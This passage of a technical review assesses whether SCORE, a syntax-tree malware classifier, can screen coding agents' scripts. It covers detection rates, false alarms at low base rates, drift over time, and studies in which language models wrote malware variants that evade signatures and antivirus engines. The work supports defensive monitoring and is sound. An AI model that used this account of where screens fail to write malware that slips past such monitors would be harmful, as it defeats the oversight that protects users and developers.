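The graph model also has a weakness. Erdemir and colleagues give every connection the same vector, so the graph doesn't record the order of a node's children. A script that copies a file and then deletes the original has the same nodes and connections as a script with those two lines reversed. The model could distinguish the two scripts only by the text of the top node, if that text includes the whole script. The sequential model receives the lines in order.

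After the last round, the model uses a gated sum to combine all the node vectors into one vector for the script. A small network calculates gates between 0 and 1 for each node, and the model multiplies the node's values by these gates and adds up the results across nodes. Gates close to 0 filter out irrelevant nodes. Erdemir and colleagues report that this weighting worked much better in practice.

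The graph model doesn't learn from single scripts with a right answer. It uses contrastive training, which compares scripts in pairs and moves their vectors closer together or further apart:

```
loss for one pair = (ℓ − s)² / 4
```

The similarity *s* of the two vectors runs from −1 to 1, and the target *ℓ* is 1 if the scripts belong together and −1 if they don't. A pair with a similarity of 0.8 has a loss of 0.01 if its scripts belong together and 0.81 if they don't.

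Erdemir and colleagues try two definitions of a matching pair. In label-wise training, any two malicious scripts match, so the model has to give a keylogger and a cryptominer similar vectors even if their code has little in common. In threat-wise training, scripts match if they belong to the same kind of threat, which is an easier pattern to find in a syntax tree. Threat-wise training detected more malware, but it needs more detailed labels, which are often missing. In the test set, the labelling tool could not extract a family name from the antivirus reports for 857 malicious scripts.

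SCORE uses XGBoost to turn the resulting vectors into a verdict. XGBoost is a program that builds decision trees one after another, each correcting errors that the earlier ones left.

### The models SCORE competed against

*Classifying Sequences of Extreme Length with Constant Memory Applied to Malware Detection* (Raff, Fleshman and colleagues, 2020) presents MalConv2, which applies convolutions to a file's raw bytes and keeps each filter's strongest response. MalConv2's predecessor could not combine evidence from distant parts of a file, for example to learn that encryption is less suspicious in a program that never touches the file system. MalConv2 adds a second network that summarises the whole file and uses that summary to suppress irrelevant responses. It has no length limit, which is an advantage over SCORE on large scripts.

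*Unified Abstract Syntax Tree Representation Learning for Cross-Language Program Classification* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2022) introduced SAST, GAST and UAST to recognise which programming exercise a piece of code solves. SAST uses attention and a bidirectional LSTM on the flattened tree, GAST blends each node's vector with those of its neighbours, and UAST joins the outputs of both. Their input is the tree without byte-strings.

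The last competitor uses CodeBERT to turn the raw code into a vector and XGBoost to label it. Unlike Varlioglu and colleagues, Erdemir and colleagues gave CodeBERT no tree labels, and they don't mention training it further on malware.

### Time per file

Erdemir and colleagues timed all the models and two signature-based antivirus programs, ClamAV and BitDefender, on a server processor without a graphics card. The right-hand column shows their average time per file multiplied by the 10,000 actions in the Codex snapshot, assuming a single processor checks one file per action.

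| Detector | Average time per file | Time for 10,000 files |
|---|---|---|
| ClamAV, BitDefender | under 1 ms | under 10 seconds |
| GAST | 4 ms | 40 seconds |
| MalConv2 | 20 ms | 3 minutes |
| SAST | 35 ms | 6 minutes |
| UAST | 40 ms | 7 minutes |
| SCORE, sequential model | 45 ms | 8 minutes |
| SCORE, graph model | 250 ms | 42 minutes |
| CodeBERT with XGBoost | 800 ms | 2 hours 13 minutes |

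A delay of 45 ms before each command would hardly be noticeable, since an agent usually takes longer than that to write the command. At 800 ms, a task with 200 short commands would take almost three minutes longer. The delay matters less if the check runs only at the edge of a sandbox, as in Codex, where 720 of the 10,000 actions reached the reviewer. Even CodeBERT with XGBoost would check those 720 in about ten minutes of computing time, spread over all the users.

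SCORE's sequential model takes less than a fifth of the time its graph model takes and detected slightly more malware in the same tests, so there is little reason to choose the slower graph model.

These averages may not hold for an agent's commands. Most commands are much shorter than the files in SCORE's collection, but the sequential model pads short scripts to a fixed length, so it may take almost as long on a one-line command as on a full script. Erdemir and colleagues also don't say whether their times include parsing. In JaSt, parsing took 85% of the total time and the forest's verdicts took less than 1%, but JaSt uses a different parser, written in JavaScript.

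An average also doesn't show how long the slowest files take, and an agent that needs a verdict before continuing has to wait for each of them. For JStap's most detailed graph, one construction step took 9 ms for the median file, 369 ms on average and 27 seconds in the worst case. SCORE's limit of 700 nodes should prevent such long delays in the model itself, but the parser still has to read the whole file.

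A screen can also reserve slow checks for the files that need them. Fass and colleagues ran three versions of JStap on each file and accepted the verdict when all three agreed. They agreed on 93% of files, and 99.7% of those verdicts were correct. A second group of three versions agreed on most of the rest. That left less than 1% of the files for dynamic analysis, which is far slower. About half of the files in that collection were malicious JavaScript, so the share left over could be quite different for a coding agent's commands.

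## Reading the published accuracy and estimating false alarms

SCORE's best model detected 98.1% of malicious scripts and wrongly flagged 0.17% of benign ones in a test set that was half malware. Nearly all the scripts a coding agent runs are probably harmless, so to estimate how the model would do as a screen, a reader has to know what was in the test set and recalculate for a much lower share of malware.

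### The scripts in the collection

Erdemir and colleagues collected 412,257 scripts. About two thirds are benign Python files from GitHub repositories with at least 1,000 stars.

| Language | Benign | Malicious | In the balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 335,090 | 16,090 | 32,180 |
| Bash | 27,658 | 30,919 | 55,316 |
| Perl | 1,250 | 1,250 | 2,500 |

The balanced set is a random sample of about 90,000 scripts, half malicious and half benign in each language. Ten twelfths went into training, one twelfth into validation (checking the model during development) and one twelfth into the final test. The headline detection rates all come from the test set, which has about 3,750 malicious and 3,750 benign scripts. Only 104 of the malicious test scripts are in Perl, so one more miss would lower the true positive rate (TPR) for Perl by almost one percentage point.

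The malware includes scripts that at least ten VirusTotal engines had flagged and honeypot scripts unknown to VirusTotal. The researchers grouped the honeypot scripts by fuzzy hashing, which gives files with similar content similar fingerprints, and security engineers checked every group. These hand-checked scripts make up 839 of the 3,750 in the test. Hardly any of them can be in Python, because the honeypot caught only 99 malicious Python scripts. The "malicious" label on a Python script therefore means little more than that at least ten antivirus engines had flagged it.

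The rule of ten also excludes doubtful cases from the collection, namely VirusTotal scripts flagged by one to nine engines. This makes the labels more reliable, but a screen has to classify doubtful scripts too. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018), a study of Android malware, similarly left out apps that only one to three engines had flagged. These made up about 13% of its source archive.

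Erdemir and colleagues classify 37% of the malicious training scripts with VirusTotal reports as downloaders, 34% as grayware, and 6% as backdoors. Only 73 of the more than 29,000 scripts are ransomware. A single family of Mac adware, Bundlore, makes up 30%, which is somewhat surprising in a collection meant to represent attacks on cloud servers.

The large number of Bundlore scripts in the test raises the best model's TPR only slightly. The model caught 791 of 793, and without them its TPR would still be about 97.6%. Its performance on small families is less certain. It missed all six test scripts across four of them (yellowdye, pyagent, remoteshell and c99shell) and caught six of seven scripts labelled as ransomware, but these samples are too small to give a meaningful detection rate.

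### The results

The table gives the published rates, with the number of missed scripts worked out from them.

| Detector | Input | TPR | Missed, of 3,750 | False positive rate (FPR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClamAV | signatures | 17.0% | 3,114 | 0 |
| BitDefender | signatures | 74.8% | 945 | 0 |
| GAST | tree only | 53.7% | 1,736 | 0.192% |
| SAST | tree only | 91.2% | 332 | 0.184% |
| UAST | tree only | 92.4% | 285 | 0.185% |
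| CodeBERT with XGBoost | text | 93.7% | 235 | 0.192% |
| MalConv2 | bytes | 94.4% | 211 | 0.188% |
| MalConv2 | tree and text | 95.0% | 187 | 0.180% |
| SCORE, sequential | highlighting labels and text | 95.7% | 160 | 0.185% |
| SCORE, sequential, depth-first | tree and text | 96.1% | 145 | 0.180% |
| SCORE, graph, label-wise | tree and text | 96.6% | 128 | 0.185% |
| SCORE, graph, threat-wise | tree and text | 97.9% | 80 | 0.185% |
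| SCORE, sequential, breadth-first | tree and text | 98.1% | 72 | 0.172% |

The abstract of the SCORE paper reports a TPR "up to 81% higher" than that of leading antivirus products. That figure is the gap to ClamAV in percentage points, while the gap to BitDefender, the commercial product, is 23 points. Erdemir and colleagues attribute the weak results of both products partly to commercial antivirus programs mainly targeting Windows executables.

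The learned models all have nearly the same FPR because the researchers held it at around 0.17% and then compared how much malware each model caught. This is a sensible way to compare detectors, but it makes the FPR a weak basis for predicting false alarms. On 3,750 benign scripts, 0.17% is six or seven false alarms. With so few, the true rate for scripts of this kind could easily be anywhere from 0.06% to 0.35%. If the researchers chose the thresholds using the test scripts, they set the 0.17% themselves, and it doesn't measure how often the models would flag new benign scripts.

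The zeros for the two antivirus programs need the same caution. A program that wrongly flags one benign script in 1,250 would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 3,750 of them.

Small differences in TPR are also weak evidence that one model is better than another. The best sequential model and the best graph model differ by eight detected scripts, and a different random sample of test scripts could reverse their order.

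### How much the tree adds

A learned model can beat signatures without a syntax tree, so the antivirus comparison doesn't show whether the tree improves detection. MalConv2 detects 94.4% from raw bytes alone. SCORE's best model detects 3.7 points more, or 139 scripts, but the two models differ in design as well as input, so the tree may not explain the whole gap.

Erdemir and colleagues trained MalConv2 twice, changing only the input. Its TPR rose from 94.4% on raw bytes to 95.0% on SCORE's tree features written out as a string of bytes, which means it detected 24 more malicious scripts. This gain may understate what the tree contributes, because SCORE's features stop at 700 nodes while the raw bytes cover the whole file. MalConv2 therefore gained structure but lost the rest of many long scripts.

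Much of the syntax tree's value in the tests of SCORE's sequential model may come from providing a good way to shorten long files. The model detects 95.7% with a syntax highlighter's labels and no tree, and only 96.1% with a tree listed in depth-first order. Detection rises to 98.1% when the same tree is listed in breadth-first order, which fits more of a long script under the node limit. That advantage would disappear on a ten-line script, because every node fits under the limit.

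The models given the syntax tree without the text do worse than the one given only bytes, probably in part because they are simpler networks. GAST has an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.994, which means that a randomly chosen malicious script has a 99.4% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Yet GAST catches only 53.7% of the malware when the threshold is strict enough to keep the FPR below 0.2%, because enough benign scripts also score highly. AUROC is a poor guide for choosing a screen, since a screen can only operate at low FPRs.

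The published results don't include a run of SCORE's own sequential model on the text alone, which would settle how much the syntax tree adds. Going by the available figures, raw text accounts for most of the detection, and the tree adds between half a point and four points, much less than 81. That gain is still useful, because moving from 94.4% to 98.1% removes two thirds of the missed malware.

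### Which scripts the models misjudge

Erdemir and colleagues examined the false alarms and found two main causes. Some scripts contained long strings of numbers typed in by hand, which resemble obfuscated code. Others contained non-English characters, which attackers sometimes use to hide what a script does. The researchers attribute both causes to the raw text rather than the tree, and they suggest giving the text less weight. They report no test of this change, and it might let more malware through, given how much of the detection seems to depend on the text.

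False alarms of this kind would affect some users more than others. A developer who comments code in Russian, or keeps tables of measurements inside scripts, would probably see far more of them than the average user.

Most of the missed malware was in long scripts whose harmful part came after the cut-off. Breadth-first order helped a lot with Bash, and raising the limits helped with the other two languages. The researchers also propose moving a window over the file so that the model processes all of it, but they leave this for later work.

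Some of the test scripts give a hint of how well the model detects malware that antivirus engines miss. VirusTotal's engines had passed 86 of them as benign, and the model caught 79 (91.9%). This rate may be too high, because the researchers describe the group as scripts that their own model had identified, so it consists partly of the model's successes. The model caught 97.9% of the scripts that VirusTotal had never received, which is close to its overall rate. But many of these scripts came from groups of similar files, so the training set may well have contained near-copies.

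Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, is 99.1% for Bash, 97.4% for Python and 96.7% for Perl. If the FPR for Python is also about 0.17%, an accuracy of 97.4% on a balanced set means that the model catches about 95% of malicious Python, which is below the headline TPR of 98.1%. The accuracies by language imply roughly 117 errors on the test set, whereas the headline TPR and FPR imply 78. The researchers may have used a different threshold for the comparison by language.

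### Testing on later malware

In real use, a screen has to classify scripts written after its training ended. SCORE's test was easier because its VirusTotal malware dates from 2019 to 2024, and random sampling mixed the years across the training and test sets. The model could therefore train on a script from 2024 and be tested on one from 2020. The two sets also have similar shares of malware families. Bundlore, for example, makes up 29.70% of the VirusTotal-reported malware in the training set and 29.71% in the test set, whereas the next big family to appear in real use would be absent from the training set.

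Pendlebury and colleagues measured how much this matters for Android apps. They took 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware, and rebuilt or reran two well-known classifiers, DREBIN and MaMaDroid. When the training and test sets both mixed apps from all three years, the F1 score (which combines precision and TPR) was 0.91 for DREBIN and 0.83 for MaMaDroid. When the researchers trained both classifiers on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32. They attribute the gap to random splitting, which puts close relatives from one malware family into both the training set and the test set. The same problem casts doubt on JaSt's best figure.

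From this they derive three rules for a realistic test:

- Every training example must be older than every test example.
- The malicious and the benign examples must come from the same period.
- The share of malware in the test must match the share in real use.

SCORE's main test breaks the first rule and almost certainly the third. It may also break the second, because the benign scripts come from new cloud machines and GitHub repositories and may be newer than the malware. If so, the model could learn to tell the two apart by age. Old Python scripts, for example, often use Python 2's `print` statement, which is visible in a syntax tree. A model that treated this statement as a sign of malware would do well in the test without recognising malicious behaviour.

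Pendlebury and colleagues also define a score for how well a classifier holds up over time, the area under time (AUT):

```
AUT = 1/(N − 1) · Σ [ f(k) + f(k+1) ] / 2,   for k = 1 to N − 1
```

Here *N* is the number of test periods and *f(k)* is the classifier's result, such as its F1 score, in period *k*. If a classifier scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three successive months, its AUT is (0.8 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.7. Over 24 months, DREBIN had an AUT of 0.58 and a neural network using the same features had 0.64, although the two had looked about equally good when tested with the years mixed. The ranking of the models in SCORE's results could also change if they were tested over time.

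Android apps are not scripts, and other kinds of malware seem to change more slowly. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the study, found less change over time in Windows programs and PDF files. *AsmRAG* (2026), a study of malware in compiled programs, supports this with a time-ordered test of EMBER, an established detector whose F1 score fell from 0.948 to 0.905 over about 18 months.

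Detection rates drop steeply over time for malicious packages in public code libraries, which are the most similar to SCORE's scripts. In *MalGuard*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained four standard models on Python packages from 2021 and 2022. The models caught 80% to 82% of malicious packages from those years, but only 51% to 57% of those from 2024. EA4MP, a more elaborate detector based on a language model, fell from 91% to 71%.

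*How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested existing detectors on JavaScript packages from different years. One detector, Cerebro, takes its features from syntax trees, as SCORE does. It caught 76.6% of the malicious packages from 2022 and 27.0% of those from 2024 and 2025.

Guo and colleagues conclude that several of the detectors did worse because malicious packages became simpler. The average number of calls to sensitive functions in each package fell from 12.5 in 2021 to 6.8 in 2023. By 2024 and 2025, about one in eight made only one or two such calls, often just to run a single shell command. Code like this is hard to tell from an ordinary build script. For Cerebro, they conclude instead that the attack code had moved away from what the model learned in training. ProfMal, a detector trained on more recent examples, still dropped from 90%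 to 66% between 2021 and 2023.

It is less clear whether old classifiers also raise more false alarms. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) trained models on Android apps from 2013 and 2014 and tested them on apps from as late as 2025. The model that did best on the original period had an F1 score of 97% there, but 47% on apps from 2018 onwards. All of the loss came from missed malware. The share of malware it missed rose from 2% to 64%, while the FPR fell from 2.7% to 1.3%. On the Python packages of Gao and colleagues, the errors included both missed malware and false alarms. They tested on equal numbers of malicious and benign packages, so the FPR can be calculated from their precision and TPR. For the random forest, it is about 2% for the original years and 20% for 2024.

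These studies don't establish how much to lower SCORE's 98.1% figure. Even for one classifier and one collection, the result depends on the years chosen, an effect that *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) calls "temporal luck". But results in these studies are consistently lower for malware that appears after training, so 98.1% is best treated as an upper limit for such malware.

A time-ordered test of SCORE should be possible. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) warns that no evaluation method can make up for undated data, but VirusTotal records when its engines first detected a file. The researchers could, for example, train on malware from before 2023 and test on the rest. They would also need dates for the benign scripts, and GitHub's version histories could provide many of them.

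### False alarms when malware is rare

The third rule, a realistic share of malware, matters even if nothing changes over time. Pendlebury and colleagues tested one version of MaMaDroid with the years in the right order. The same classifier had an F1 score of 0.96 when 90% of the test apps were malware and 0.30 when 10% were.

SCORE's published precision of 99.8% likewise applies only to a collection that is half malware. For any other base rate *b*, the formula is:

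```
precision = (TPR · b) / (TPR · b + FPR · (1 − b))
```

Suppose agents run one million scripts and 1 in 1,000 is malicious. Of the 1,000 malicious scripts, SCORE's best model would catch about 981 and miss 19. Of the 999,000 benign scripts, it would flag 0.172%, or about 1,718. Precision is then 981 out of 2,699, or about 36%, so nearly two thirds of the alarms would be false. If only 1 in 10,000 scripts is malicious, the model would catch about 98 of 100 and raise about 1,720 false alarms. Precision would then be about 5%, and a person checking the alarms would review 18 or 19 scripts for each malicious one.

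These results depend heavily on the FPR, and six or seven errors are too few to estimate it well. Erdemir and colleagues also ran the model on two other sets of benign scripts. Its accuracy for Python was 99.95% on the scripts left over from the balanced set (about 310,000 in all) and 91.1% on scripts from VirusTotal that no engine had flagged. Every script in these sets counts as benign, so each wrong verdict is a false alarm, and the FPRs are 0.048% and 8.9%. The next table repeats the calculation with these rates, keeping the TPR at 98.1%.

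| Source of the FPR | FPR | False alarms per million scripts | Precision at 1 in 1,000 | Precision at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-over benign scripts, Python | 0.048% | about 480 | 67% | 17% |
| Balanced test set | 0.172% | about 1,720 | 36% | 5% |
| Unflagged VirusTotal scripts, Python | 8.9% | about 89,000 | 1% | 0.1% |

The first rate comes from by far the largest sample, but it probably makes the classifier look better than it is. The left-over scripts come from the same sources as the benign training scripts, and files from one GitHub project, or from two freshly installed Ubuntu machines, can be nearly identical. Also, by the researchers' counts, the balanced set used up every benign Bash and Perl script, so only Python scripts should have been left over. Yet they report an accuracy of 99.93% for Bash and 99.1% for Perl on the left-over scripts. Until someone explains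 where the left-over Bash and Perl scripts came from, only the Python figure is usable.

The VirusTotal rate is probably too high because, as Erdemir and colleagues point out, a script that no engine flags may still be malware, in which case the model was right to flag it. But even if nine in ten of the flagged scripts were undiscovered malware, the FPR would still be almost 1%, more than five times the rate on the balanced set, and precision at 1 in 1,000 would be about 9%. People also tend to upload files to VirusTotal because they seem suspicious, so its benign scripts are probably harder to judge than average. For Bash, accuracy on the VirusTotal set was 94.9%, so the model flagged about one script in twenty.

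A live trial suggests that good precision is possible when malware is rare. Gao and colleagues ran MalGuard, their own detector, on all 64,348 packages uploaded to the Python Package Index in a little over five weeks. It flagged 144, and manual review confirmed 113 as malicious, a precision of 78%. Its precision on a balanced test set had been 99.6%. At least 1 in 570 of the uploads was malicious, and at that base rate SCORE's published rates would give a precision of about 50%. The 31 false alarms amount to an FPR of 0.048%, the same as SCORE's on the left-over Python scripts. Most were harmless test packages that called suspicious functions. Nobody knows how many malicious packages MalGuard missed, because the researchers reviewed only what it flagged.

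A public package library attracts attackers, so malware is probably more common there than among the scripts an agent runs in ordinary work. At a lower base rate, a classifier needs a stricter threshold to keep the same share of its alarms genuine. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a detector for the same library that its developers tuned to an FPR of 0.1% before using it on new uploads. For half of all alarms to be genuine at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the FPR would have to be about 0.01%, or one false alarm in 10,000 benign scripts. SCORE's test set is too small to show whether a model achieves this. There are enough left-over scripts to show it, but the researchers do not report how much malware the model would still catch at such a threshold.

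For developers, the number of interruptions may matter more than precision. If an agent runs 200 harmless scripts per task, an FPR of 0.048% would cause a false alarm in about one task in ten, and an FPR of 0.172% in about one in three. At 8.9%, each task would have about 18 false alarms, and most developers would disable the classifier before finishing their first task.

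## Checking whether the classifier transfers to code written by agents

SCORE's published error rates may not hold for a coding agent's scripts, because classifiers often lose accuracy on code that differs from their training data, a problem called distribution shift. Running a trained classifier on many agent-written scripts, some malicious and most harmless, and counting its errors would test this directly. No published study appears to have done this with a syntax-tree or token classifier for Bash, Python or Perl, so all the available evidence is indirect.

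### The closest published tests

In *MalGEN*, Saha and Shukla (2025) had eight openly downloadable code models write Python malware from 120 short descriptions of what it should do. Each model was asked for a Linux and a Windows version of every program. Of the 1,920 attempts, 977 produced an executable program. VirusTotal's engines missed 45.71% of these, or about 447.

That result is weak evidence about script classifiers, because the experiment's last step packaged each Python script into a standalone executable. Such a file normally doesn't contain the script as plain text, so the engines had a different task from SCORE's. A script classifier might have done better with the original text. But some engines may have reacted to the packaging tool rather than the code, which would make the detection rate look too high. Saha and Shukla kept logs of the source code, so someone with access to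 them could test a script classifier on the same scripts. But the largest of the eight models has only about 7 billion parameters, and today's coding agents use far more capable ones.

The same question arises in vulnerability detection, where *LLMVul* (2026) cites earlier evidence that detectors trained on existing collections of code may not generalise to model-written code, because its flaws have a different structure. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026) describes a likely cause. Classifiers often learn superficial cues that recur in their training projects, and they do worse on unfamiliar projects and code structures. A malware classifier could have the same weakness, though perhaps to a lesser degree, because a downloader must contain code that downloads something, while a vulnerability may be just a missing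 check.

### How model-written code differs from human code

Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, took functions from more than 34,000 GitHub repositories and had three families of models write the same functions from their docstrings, the comments that describe what a function does. This gave them 787,562 pairs in Python, Java and C. The models' functions had roughly half as many lines as the human ones. They also had about half the cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through a function. (A function without branches scores 1, and each `if` or loop adds 1.)

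Part of this gap may come from the set-up. A docstring rarely mentions every special case that a human-written function has picked up over years of bug fixes, so a model working from the docstring has less to write. Agents may write longer code in real projects. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) compares pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from agents and people. The agents touched fewer files and deleted less code than people did, but added about as much.

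Improta and colleagues also measured how predictable each piece of code is from the pieces before it. By this measure, the models' code formed a group separate from human code. When the researchers controlled for size, complexity carried little information, but predictability still separated the two groups.

Model-written code also differs from human code in layout. Nirob, Ehsan and colleagues (2026), in *Whitespaces Don't Lie*, trained a random forest to tell the two apart, and it achieved an F1 score of 0.971 on 100,000 new samples. The most useful features included average indentation, the share of blank lines and an estimate of the syntax tree's depth. However, the test samples came from the same benchmark as the training samples, so the F1 score probably overstates how well the method would work on code from other sources.

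*AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, in which detectors trained on Python, Java and C++ were applied to other languages and other kinds of program, such as research code. Some of these detectors used features from tree-sitter, the parser that SCORE-T uses, including counts of node types and the density of empty lines. The researchers conclude that performance was far below what practical use requires, particularly when the language or the kind of program changed. The differences between human and model-written code seem to be real, but they vary between settings, so measurements on Python functions are a poor guide to an agent's Bash commands.

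The models also differ from one another. In *Code Fingerprints* (2026), models that solved the same programming tasks showed consistent preferences in code length, naming, indentation and comments. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2026) covers 65,663 Python programs from 73 models. Models that solved a similar share of the tasks could still write quite different code, differing most clearly on measures of structure and maintainability.

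The evidence is mixed for complete coding agents. In *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026), a classifier identified which of five agents had submitted a pull request with an F1 score of 97.2%. But many of the features that distinguished the agents were outside the code, such as how an agent formats its commit messages. The exception was Claude Code, which the classifier recognized by its conditionals and comments. *AgenTag* (2026) tested text and code changes separately. The text of pull requests and commit messages gave a score of 0.89, compared with 0.91 for all the evidence together. The code changes added little in any of the four representations tested.

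A malware classifier reads only the code, so the agents may look more alike to it than the 97.2% suggests. If so, an FPR measured on one agent would be a reasonable first estimate for another. This is only an inference, and the consistent differences reported in *Code Fingerprints* are evidence against it.

### What the differences could do to false alarms

Some of these differences would not appear in SCORE's input. The next table shows how each would affect the two kinds of information in SCORE-T, assuming it uses tree-sitter's named nodes.

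| Difference | Effect on node types | Effect on text |
|---|---|---|
| Indentation and blank lines | none | some, if higher nodes keep their full text |
| Names | none | different text |
| Comments | one more node for each comment | more text |
| Fewer branches | fewer nodes for `if` statements and loops | less text |
| Shorter scripts | fewer nodes and more padding | less text |

Differences in layout, which Nirob and colleagues found useful, would therefore hardly affect the syntax tree, but they would change the input to MalConv2, which reads raw bytes, including every space and blank line.

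What the scripts do may matter more than how they look. Most of SCORE's benign scripts, from cloud machines and GitHub, are probably finished files that somebody meant to keep. An agent also writes throwaway scripts, for example to inspect a data file or try out a library. These are probably much rarer in the training data. (Some of the GitHub code may itself be model-written. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* warns of such contamination in a collection of 6,618 supposedly human pull requests.)

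Erdemir and colleagues warn about gaps of this kind. They write that the model might flag all network communication as malicious if none of the benign training scripts communicated over a network, and that it might miss actual credential theft if too many of the benign scripts resembled it.

A static classifier could plausibly mistake an agent's software installation for malware. To set up a project, an agent may download an archive, unpack it, run the program inside and delete the archive. A short malicious script that SCORE caught and VirusTotal's engines missed follows nearly the same steps. The two differ mainly in where the archive comes from and what it contains. Only the address appears in the script's text, so a static classifier has little information to tell them apart. Nobody has measured how often SCORE flags harmless installations like this.

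Non-English characters caused many of SCORE's false alarms, so an agent that puts check marks or emoji in its status messages might set off more of them.

This half of the missing test would be fairly easy to run, because nearly everything an agent does in ordinary work is harmless. A team could record its agents' scripts, run the classifier on them without blocking anything, and have a person review whatever it flags. If the classifier flags none of *n* harmless scripts, the highest FPR that is still plausible follows from a short calculation:

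```
(1 − FPR)ⁿ = 0.05,   so   FPR ≈ 3/n
```

If the classifier raised no false alarms on 3,000 scripts, the team could be 95% confident that the FPR is below 0.1%. The team would need 30,000 scripts without a false alarm to be equally confident that it is below 0.01%. At an FPR of 0.01%, about half of all alarms would be genuine if 1 script in 10,000 were malicious. The calculation assumes that the scripts are independent, so an agent's 500 runs of the same test command would count as closer to one script than to 500.

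### One model, 200 versions of the same malware

Malicious agent-written scripts are harder to collect, and they would test whether the classifier can detect malware unlike its training samples. SCORE's test malware probably had close relatives in the training set, but if a model writes new code for each request, fewer of its malicious scripts will have them.

Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (2026), in *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*, measured how much the code varies. They had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model since overtaken by newer ones, repeatedly write a data-stealing program in the scripting language Lua. One part of the program finds files, one encrypts them, one sends them to a server, and a short main script runs the other three. The researchers tested every part and kept only working code. They collected 100 programs without asking for variety, then another 100 while telling the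 model to depart from its earlier versions.

To compare two programs, they used tree edit distance. This is the smallest number of changes that turns one syntax tree into the other, where each change inserts, deletes or relabels one node. Two harmless lines of Python show how it works:

```
a = 1                          a = 1 + b

module                         module
└─ expression_statement        └─ expression_statement
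   └─ assignment                  └─ assignment
      ├─ identifier                  ├─ identifier
      └─ integer                     └─ binary_operator

├─ integer

└─ identifier
```

Turning the left tree into the right one takes two insertions, one for `binary_operator` and one for the second `identifier` below it, so the distance is 2. Large programs would have large distances just because of their size, so Hortea and colleagues divide the distance by the number of nodes in the larger tree. Here that gives 2/7, or about 0.29. A result of 0 means the trees are identical, and the maximum is 1.

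The table gives the mean distance between pairs of programs.

| Part of the program | No request for variety | Request for variety |
|---|---|---|
| Finding files | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Encrypting | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Sending | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Main script | 0.085 | 0.38 |

The first three parts vary considerably even when nobody asks for variety. When the researchers grouped the file-finding parts by tree edit distance, 91% had too few close neighbours to belong to any group. A classifier that relied on near-copies of known malware would find few here.

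However, the variation is mostly in how the code carries out each step. Without a request for variety, 60 of the file-finding parts used a recursive function and 40 used a loop, but they all listed directories in the same basic way. All 100 sending parts used the same network protocol, encoding and time limit, and 89 of the 100 encrypting parts shared one general cipher design. With a request for variety, every encrypting part had a different design, and about a third of the sending parts switched to another protocol.

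Hortea and colleagues also converted the programs into vectors with UniXcoder, a pretrained code model. These vectors were much closer together than the trees. Without a request for variety, the mean distances ranged from 0.025 for the main script to 0.17 for the sending part. Even with the request, none of the means exceeded about 0.14. The researchers see this as a risk for defenders, because a model that gives all the variants similar vectors can't tell them apart. A pre-execution screen doesn't need to tell them apart, though, and might benefit if one learned pattern covers many variants. That would work only if harmless programs have clearly different vectors, and the study included no harmless programs.

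Plain signatures gave the opposite result to the tree distances. The researchers searched for short token sequences shared by the variants. One sequence matched all 100 versions of the sending part, and another matched all 100 versions of the main script. The other two parts needed at most three sequences. Since every complete program has a main script, one signature caught every variant. The shared sequences came from the boundaries between the parts, such as the line where the main script loads a module by its filename.

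This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the experiment fixed those boundaries. The parts had to fit together, so the researchers specified filenames and function names in advance. Two strangers who ask an agent for similar malware would have no reason to end up with the same names. The researchers also left out sequences made up entirely of Lua's keywords, operators and standard library names, which should reduce false alarms, but they report no test of the signatures on harmless scripts.

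There are other reasons not to apply the distances directly to SCORE. Hortea and colleagues chose Lua partly because its small standard library forces a model to write more of the code itself, which leaves more room for variation. In Python, where a single library call often does the same job, the versions would probably be more alike. The study also has no human baseline, and a hundred programmers might produce versions that differ as much or more. Finally, the distances measure how much the model's programs differ from one another, but transfer depends on how much those programs differ from the malware in the training set.

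A large distance can also be a sign of bad code. The researchers tried seven small models on the file-finding part, and in 2,480 attempts the best produced 126 programs that passed the tests. The mean distance between those programs was 0.452, higher than for Claude, but the researchers attribute this to errors such as stray English text and calls to functions that don't exist.

### Real PowerShell malware and its generated counterparts

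*AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* (Pianese, Orbinato et al., 2026) compares model-written malware with existing malware. Its dataset of existing malicious code contains 817 scripts and 1,127 one-line commands, each with a description in plain English. The researchers kept only scripts of up to about 250 lines and removed any obfuscation before writing the descriptions. They trained four openly downloadable models on most of the dataset, gave them the descriptions of 236 held-back samples, and compared what the models wrote with the originals.

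The main comparison was dynamic. The researchers ran each original and its generated counterpart in an isolated Windows machine and noted which detection rules each one triggered. The rules look for suspicious events, such as a change to the settings that makes a program start automatically. Of the 236 originals, 212 triggered at least one rule. For these, the researchers calculated the Jaccard index:

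```
J = (rules that both scripts triggered) / (rules that at least one triggered)
```

If the original triggers rules 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the generated script triggers 1, 2, 3 and 5, they share three of five rules and the index is 60%. The best model had a median index of 84.5%, and 48.4% of its scripts triggered exactly the same rules as the originals. For the other three models, between 31% and 47% of scripts did. Pianese and colleagues note that the generated code often differed from the original in its text but did the same thing.

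The study shows that a model can write different text and still produce much the same behaviour. None of these figures is a detection rate. The study reports no verdicts on the generated scripts from an antivirus product or a static classifier, and its rules work only on a script that is already running.

Even that result may not fully apply to coding agents. The four models were trained on real malware, and the descriptions listed each script's operations step by step, including which parts of Windows to use. A person who asks an agent for a keylogger in one sentence leaves most of those choices to the agent.

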